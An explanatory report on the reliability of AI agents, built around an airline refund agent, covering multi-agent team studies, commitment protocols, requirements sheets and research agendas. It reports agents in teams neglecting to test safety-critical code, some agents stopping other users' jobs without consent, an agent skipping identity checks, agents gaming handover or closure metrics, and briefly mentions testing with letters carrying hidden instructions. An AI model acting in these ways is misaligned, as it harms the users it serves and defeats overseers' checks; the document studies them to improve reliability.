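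With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. Greater capability didn't widen the gap in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An airline therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent on the same model.

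Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. The same behaviours explained the gap in the news task less well. The language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

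Having agents review each other's code did not reliably work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably work either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what safety required before dividing the work, and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The airline could similarly make one agent responsible for each passenger's whole case and let it overrule the others. The study used only Claude models, so teams of other models may respond differently.

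### Agents that serve different people

The coders shared one set of goals, whereas passengers' agents would compete for the same hotel rooms after a storm. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this kind of competition in 77 scenarios, comparing the results when each user had a separate agent with the results when a single coordinator served everyone.

In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they couldn't. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher overall,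 but a higher score did not mean that every user was better off.

Agents do not always take into account the messages they are sent. In tests where agents placed a shared food order or made a booking for a group, one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that completed the order had been sent the request at least 94% of the time, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Agents using Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the rule, against 46% without it. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference.

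Separate agents don't always do worse than a coordinator. In a clinic with urgent patients, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. But the coordinator didn't get those instructions, which were specific to the clinic.

Similar agents can also interfere with each other by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents on one model completed an average of 6 out of 8 possible jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent's instructions contained a different number, and fell to 5.1 when all nine agents had the same number.

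### Replicas, exception handlers and commitments

Researchers studied unreliable groups of agents long before language models. In *Engineering the Next Generation of Multi-Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Bairy and colleagues report on a 2025 workshop whose participants regarded coordination mechanisms and communication protocols as proven building blocks. They argue that more capable models alone do not make up for weak engineering.

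One older answer is to replicate an agent. Either several copies process every message, or a backup receives regular updates and takes over if the main agent stops. This works well for crashes, as long as the copies don't all crash together. It doesn't help with an outdated fare rule, which every copy would also apply. Copies of a language model may also respond differently to the same message, so the airline would have to make sure that only one could send a payment.

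An exception handler is a separate program that looks for signs of trouble, such as an unanswered message, and applies a stored remedy, such as giving the job to another agent. The agents can then be simpler, because they don't each need a response to every kind of failure. But somebody has to list the failures and remedies in advance, and the agents must let the handler inspect and redirect their work. The airline can require this access to its own agents but probably not to a supplier's.

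A commitment protocol suits separate companies better than joint intentions do, because it specifies what each party owes the other without requiring a shared goal or specifying how their agents work internally. A common notation is C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), which means that the debtor owes the creditor the result once the condition holds. The parties must still agree on what the messages mean, be able to tell whether someone has kept a commitment, and have a reason to keep their own, such as a contract or a deposit.

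### A purchase in which the seller's agent falls silent

Suppose a delayed flight needs 150 meals by 18:00. The airline's purchasing agent orders them from a caterer's agent for $1,800, and a payment service holds the money. The protocol contains four commitments:

- C(caterer, airline, the airline deposits $1,800, the caterer confirms the order by 15:00)
- C(caterer, airline, the airline deposits $1,800, the meals reach the gate by 18:00)
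- C(payment service, caterer, the meals reach the gate by 18:00, the caterer receives $1,800)
- C(payment service, airline, the airline cancels after a missed deadline, the airline gets its $1,800 back)

A confirmation or cancellation counts only once the payment service has recorded it. The purchase then goes as follows.

1. At 14:00 the airline's agent deposits the money. The caterer now owes both the confirmation and the meals.
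2. The caterer's agent crashes. At 15:00 the payment service has no confirmation on record. Without a protocol, the airline's agent would know only that it had received no message. The caterer might be cooking, so a second order could leave the airline with 300 meals and two bills.
3. Under the protocol, the caterer has broken a commitment, whatever the reason for the silence. The airline's agent cancels, which ends the caterer's duty to deliver, and the payment service returns the money.
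4. At 15:05 the airline's agent orders from another caterer, with almost three hours left.
5. At 16:00 the first caterer's agent restarts, finds the cancellation in the payment service's records and does not send the meals.

The commitment binds the caterer rather than its software, so an employee who noticed the crash before 15:00 could have confirmed the order by hand. If the protocol had specified only the sequence of messages, the airline's agent would have been left waiting for the next message.

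The early deadline matters most here. If the protocol had required only delivery by 18:00, the airline would have got its money back but had no time to feed its passengers. The protocol's designer has to foresee this, and the payment service has to keep working. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language add another difficulty, because "six should be fine" may or may not be a promise. The airline could let its agent discuss the menu freely but treat only messages in a fixed format as binding.

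### When one agent is the better design

Coordination takes time and money. In the comparison by Kim, Gu and colleagues, a single agent averaged 7 turns of reasoning per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44.

Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how many errors the agents share. The $1 agent gets 90% of claims right, and the $5 agent gets 99% right. A vote among three of the $1 agents costs $3 per claim. If their errors are independent, the vote has the lowest expected cost of the three options when a failure costs between about $28 and $111. If half of their errors are shared, one of the single agents always has a lower expected cost than the vote.

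Teams of agents also make it harder for people to see which agent did what. Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Conversation to Orchestration*, imagine an online seller with separate agents for sales, negotiation, refunds and reviews. If an orchestrator manages them, the seller deals with only one agent but may struggle to find out which of the others promised a buyer a discount.

Some groups of agents should stay separate even if a single agent would get better results. A coordinator that knew what every stranded passenger needed might allocate hotel rooms well, but passengers may not want the airline's agent to know the most they would pay. Separate permissions also limit the damage any one agent can do.

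The refund and rebooking agents have less reason to be separate. Each needs the passenger's booking and a record of what the other has offered, so the airline would probably do better with a single agent. The airline should still enforce the $500 limit in a conventional payment program, which would not share the language model's errors.

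## How these priorities shape requirements, tests and research agendas

A fixed $500 limit puts safety ahead of efficiency in a particular way. The airline doesn't ask whether larger unapproved payments would save enough staff time to justify the risk. It rules them out, then looks for the cheapest agent that works within the limit. Engineers can specify a whole system like this by minimising its cost subject to limits on everything else that matters:

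minimise *c*, subject to *p* ≥ 99%, *s* ≤ 2 and *t* ≤ 24 hours

Here *c* is the cost per claim, including a price on the time passengers wait, and *p* is the share of claims the agent decides correctly. *s* is the number of severe errors per 100,000 claims, and *t* is the time it takes to find and correct a wrong decision.

The usual alternative is a weighted score. Suppose the airline scores each design by adding its cost in dollars, 1 point for each percentage point of wrong decisions, 0.01 for each severe error per 100,000 claims and 0.01 for each hour of recovery time, then picks the design with the lowest total.

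| Design | Cost per claim | Correct decisions | Severe errors per 100,000 | Recovery time | Weighted score | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $0.40 | 98.8% | 30 | 30 hours | 2.20 | No |
| Agent with a payment limit | $1.60 | 99.5% | 5 | 20 hours | 2.35 | No |
| Payment limit and automatic second check | $2.00 | 99.5% | 1 | 20 hours | 2.71 | Yes |
| Clerk approves every claim | $6.00 | 99.7% | 1 | 20 hours | 6.51 | Yes |

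The agent working alone gets the best score, even though it breaks all three limits. Under these weights, saving $1 per claim makes up for 100 extra severe errors in every 100,000 claims. Since waiting time is part of the cost, a fast agent can score well despite making more of these errors. A weighted score also always produces a winner, even if every design is unacceptable. With limits, the airline may conclude that it should not deploy any of them, or should give the agent an easier job.

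An economist could fairly object that the weights are wrong. They put the cost of a severe error at $1,000, and if the airline raised that above $10,000, the design with the second check would score better. Limits also cost money to meet. Adding the second check costs $40,000 per 100,000 claims and prevents four severe errors, or $10,000 per error prevented. The airline should calculate that figure and ask whether it is reasonable. Weights suit losses that the airline can estimate and pays itself, such as a clerk's time to correct a letter. Limits are safer when the loss is hard to price or falls on someone else, such as a passenger who misses a funeral because the agent cancelled the wrong flight.

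### A requirements sheet for the refund agent

Limits are useful only if people can tell whether a system meets them. Pan, Hong and Xie say this requires a "reliability triangle": a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. If any of the three is missing, a claim that the system meets a limit has no clear meaning. Without a failure definition, for example, a payment to the wrong person could be counted towards "99% correct" because the amount was right.

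They recommend writing these things down before giving a system more autonomy. A sheet for the refund agent might look like this, with illustrative thresholds.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Job | Decide refund claims for cancelled flights and pay valid ones of up to $500 |
| Operating envelope | Messages in English about tickets bought directly from the airline, up to 5,000 a day, with the booking system working; no bereavement claims |
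| Failure | The agent gets the decision or amount wrong, pays without checking identity, changes a booking without the passenger's consent, or gives a reason that the booking and fare rules don't support |
| Severe failure | The agent pays the wrong person, discloses another passenger's data, or cancels a flight the passenger still needs |
| Limits | Failures on at most 1% of the claims it decides; at most 2 severe failures per 100,000 claims |
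| Evidence before launch | At most 20 failures in 3,000 randomly chosen claims; no severe failures in 150,000 claims, with clerks approving every action |
| Recovery | Staff correct at least 95% of wrong decisions within 24 hours of the decision, and succeed in 60 drills in a row |
| Handover to staff | The agent passes on claims that exceed $500, fall outside the envelope or contain conflicting facts, with a record of what it has checked and promised; at most 15% of claims |
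| Retest | After any change to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or fare rules, or if unfamiliar kinds of claim exceed 5% of a week's total |

The definition of failure covers how the agent works as well as what it decides. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that skips the identity check because a caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller really is the passenger, so nothing goes wrong, but a fraudster who guessed a reference could gain access the same way. A test that measured only results would count the call as a success.

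To be likely to pass the test in the evidence row, an agent needs a true failure rate well below the 1% limit. The airline can accept at most 20 failures in 3,000 claims if it wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. An agent that fails on 0.9% of claims meets the limit but would average 27 failures in the test, so it would usually be rejected. One that fails on 0.5% would pass about nine times in ten.

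Severe failures take longer to test for because they are rare. At 5,000 claims a day, a test of 150,000 claims takes 30 days, and a single severe failure would extend it to about 47. The airline can look for such failures sooner through what reliability engineers call accelerated testing. Pan, Hong and Xie describe three versions: running more tasks than usual, feeding the system difficult or corrupted inputs, and worsening its operating environment. For the refund agent, these could be a surge of storm-related claims within an hour, letters with hidden instructions, and a booking system that keeps timing out. Such tests show how the agent fails, but they don't measure how often it will fail in normal use.

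After launch, the airline has to record how many claims the agent handles as well as how many go wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie show why, using California's records from December 2017 to November 2019 of disengagements, the times when a test car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo had the most disengagements, at 224, and Pony AI the fewest, at 43, but Waymo had the lowest rate, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles compared with 0.225 for Pony AI. Waymo's rate also seemed to be falling slightly, but its disengagements varied so much from month to month that the trend could have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that it was better to keep monitoring Waymo's rate than to report progress.

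The handover row limits how many claims the agent can pass on. Without that limit, an agent could pass on every claim and have a perfect record without doing any work. The airline can also use the 15% limit to work out how many clerks it has to keep.

The retest row affects how the airline should build the agent. If the only protection against paying the wrong person is the model's judgement, every new model needs another 150,000 supervised claims. If a separate program can send money only to the card that bought the ticket, that protection doesn't depend on the model, and most of the evidence for it remains valid after an update. Frequent model updates therefore give the airline a financial as well as a safety reason to keep its most important limits outside the model.

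### Requirements that are hard to write

The sheet was fairly easy to write because refund claims have right answers. Abeywickrama and colleagues consider specifying autonomous systems "more a craft" than a science. They also criticise developers who specify by efficiency measures, and that criticism applies even to refunds. If the airline told its developers to maximise claims closed per dollar, an agent could do well by rejecting difficult claims, since a rejected claim counts as closed and the airline pays nothing on it.

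Accuracy can be a misleading target too. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite AI systems that detected COVID-19 in medical scans with high accuracy by relying on irrelevant features of the images. Such a system meets an accuracy requirement for the wrong reason and may fail at another hospital. To prevent this, the developers would have needed to specify which differences between images should not affect the diagnosis. That is difficult because radiologists have never written down everything they look for, and they don't always agree.

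Many existing rules were written for people. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers who have overtaken to move back to the left "as soon as you can" but not to "cut in". Learner drivers work out what this means through practice, and an examiner checks that they interpret it as other drivers do. Software needs something more explicit, such as a minimum gap, but the right gap depends on the speed, the road and the weather. The Code also tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. To follow that rule, a driverless car has to predict what the other driver will do, so its safety depends on assumptions about people that may be false.

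Other systems are hard to specify for different reasons. Engineers can specify what each robot in a swarm does, but the result they care about emerges from how the robots interact. A drone that learns to land in gusty wind needs a requirement that covers conditions it never met in training. Rescue robots in a disaster also have to respect social, legal and ethical norms that may change with the emergency.

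These examples come from a 2021 workshop of British researchers, who deliberately left formal notation for later. That was sensible, since stating the wrong requirement precisely would not help. But as a result, their paper shows where specifications fail better than it shows how to write good ones.

### What the research agendas ask for

The workshop was part of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. UKRI, the national research funder, put £33 million into the programme, according to its *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*. The money supported six research projects, on functionality, governance and regulation, resilience, trust, verifiability and security. A central hub coordinated them and, according to Horizon, also ran public engagement and training programmes.

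Much of the programme's output was research and policy advice. The University of Southampton's *Trustworthy autonomous systems* page lists responses to consultations on regulating automated vehicles and on how algorithms can harm consumers, and a report on the armed forces' trust in autonomous systems. The programme also presented talks and demonstrations at UKRI's *TAS Showcase 2024* conference (2024). These outputs may have improved regulation, but they don't show whether any system in use became more reliable.

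*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) offers more recent guidance for workplaces that use AI agents. Its 27 draft guidelines came from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 papers, and were cut to 24 after ten more experts tried them out. The guidelines set out what the agent, the person working with it, the team's designer and the organisation should do. For example, an agent should tell people its limitations, and an organisation should regularly audit its teams.

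The table compares this guidance and the UK programme with three other agendas.

| Agenda | What it funds or asks for | Closest it comes to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| UK programme | Research in six areas, public engagement, training | Resilience is one of the six areas |
| Farrell and colleagues, 2026 workshop report | Shared test cases and evidence templates within 10 years; reusable assurance arguments within 20 | Systems that check themselves and fail safely, in more than 20 years |
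| Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025 workshop | Explainable agents, better models of the environment, ways to handle change, communication standards | Agents that adapt when their surroundings change |
| Yurrita and colleagues | 24 guidelines for teams of people and agents | Correcting agents that stray from the team's goals |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Benchmarks that vary the conditions, design for reliability, use of reliability measures in deployment decisions, stricter requirements for more autonomy | Tests of how agents cope with failed tools |

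All five agendas treat good average performance as insufficient, and the four more recent ones call for checking or adjustment as systems and their surroundings change. Farrell and colleagues want assurance to continue throughout a system's life. Rabanser and colleagues want researchers to repeat their tests at intervals, because changes to the websites and databases an agent uses can make it perform worse even when nobody has changed the agent itself. The retest row in the refund agent's sheet follows the same principle.

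They differ more over who should act and how soon. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores before an agent moves from a trial to real use, which any airline could do now. Farrell and colleagues' timetable looks slow by comparison, because an airline that already lets AI rebook passengers can't wait up to ten years for an evidence template. Language models that write machine-checkable proofs could also make some of the later tools available sooner.

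The choice of priorities depends partly on who makes it. At the 2025 workshop, participants gave eight votes to modelling the environment, seven to explainability, six to communication and five to dynamic environments. Acceptance of agents also got five but did not make the final four. Testing and safety received fewer votes. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were self-selected. With totals this small, a few different people could have changed the list. The exercise used a disaster rescue with drones as its example, which probably drew attention to changing environments. A group that had discussed refunds might have worried more about wrong payments.

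The human-agent guidelines have a similar limit. Evaluators found them relevant to coding and legal work, but some doubted that they suited a travel assistant, and one asked, "Who is the team here?" The guidelines fit a clerk who works with the refund agent every day better than a passenger who uses it once. Some experts at the first workshop thought that agents should not be allowed to go ahead with payments at all. Such a ban would prevent the worst refund errors, but it would also stop an agent from refunding $30 to the right card and saving a passenger a week's wait.

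### Why recovery gets so little attention

Most of these agendas include recovery, but they seldom set a measurable target for it. Even the UK researchers' specification challenge for resilience concerned how to describe human behaviour so that people and machines can cooperate, and included no target for how quickly the system should be working again. Describing human behaviour does matter for recovery, because a machine that misjudges what people will do can make an emergency worse.

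Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave out repair time because they regard it as a property of the infrastructure that runs an agent, not of the agent's behaviour. This is partly right, since the time needed to recover a wrong payment depends mostly on banks and staff. But noticing a failed payment, reporting it or blindly resending it is part of the agent's behaviour, and researchers can test it by planting faults. Pan, Hong and Xie accordingly add recoverability to Rabanser and colleagues' four dimensions. They would measure the time to detect a failure, the time to repair it and how often a rollback succeeds.

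The larger gap is in records from real use. Pan, Hong and Xie say that recent experiments test whether agents recover from failures, but mostly with simulated tasks or faults the researchers invented. They want a shared repository that records each failure along with the amount of work the system did, its version, its tools and its permissions. If it also recorded when someone noticed and fixed each failure, airlines could compare recovery times instead of guessing at a reasonable limit. Companies have little reason to publish their failures voluntarily, so a regulator or a large customer would probably have to insist on such a repository.

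The agendas also contain little about what users would give up. Their goals include explainable, safe and adaptable systems, but their headline priorities don't include research on whether a passenger would wait a day for a more reliable decision. Without that evidence, the people who write the requirements will set the 99% and 24-hour figures by judgement.

### Who can afford the requirements

Requirements like these can favour large companies. An airline with 5,000 claims a day could finish its 150,000 supervised claims in a month, while one with 200 a day would need more than two years. Even the smaller test of 3,000 claims would cost each airline $9,000 at $3 per check, or about 12 cents per claim over the first year for the small airline and half a cent for the large one.

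Error limits can also keep out systems that would help. Suppose clerks get 2% of claims wrong and a new agent gets 1.5% wrong. A 1% limit would bar the agent, and passengers would face 500 more mistakes per 100,000 claims while the developers improved it. A better starting limit would be the clerks' current error rate, with a date for tightening it.

The best reply to both objections is to match the requirements to the agent's autonomy and the harm it can do. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. The small airline could begin by letting the agent draft decisions for clerks to approve. After the 3,000-claim test, it could let the agent pay up to $50 per claim to the card that bought the ticket. If the agent then wrongly paid all of a day's 200 claims, the airline would lose at most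 $10,000, so it needs less evidence than the large airline, which could lose $250,000 under the same rule.

This works less well for harm to individuals. Disclosing a passenger's medical details does the passenger the same harm whether the airline is large or small. The small airline shouldn't get a looser limit on such failures, but it can avoid much of the testing by giving the agent no access to medical records. Starting with human approval also helps only if clerks properly check the agent's decisions. If a clerk has 18 seconds per claim, the airline could call its agent supervised and qualify for the lighter requirements while providing little supervision. The sheet for a supervised agent therefore needs its own test, in which the airline plants wrong decisions among the drafts and counts how many the clerks catch.
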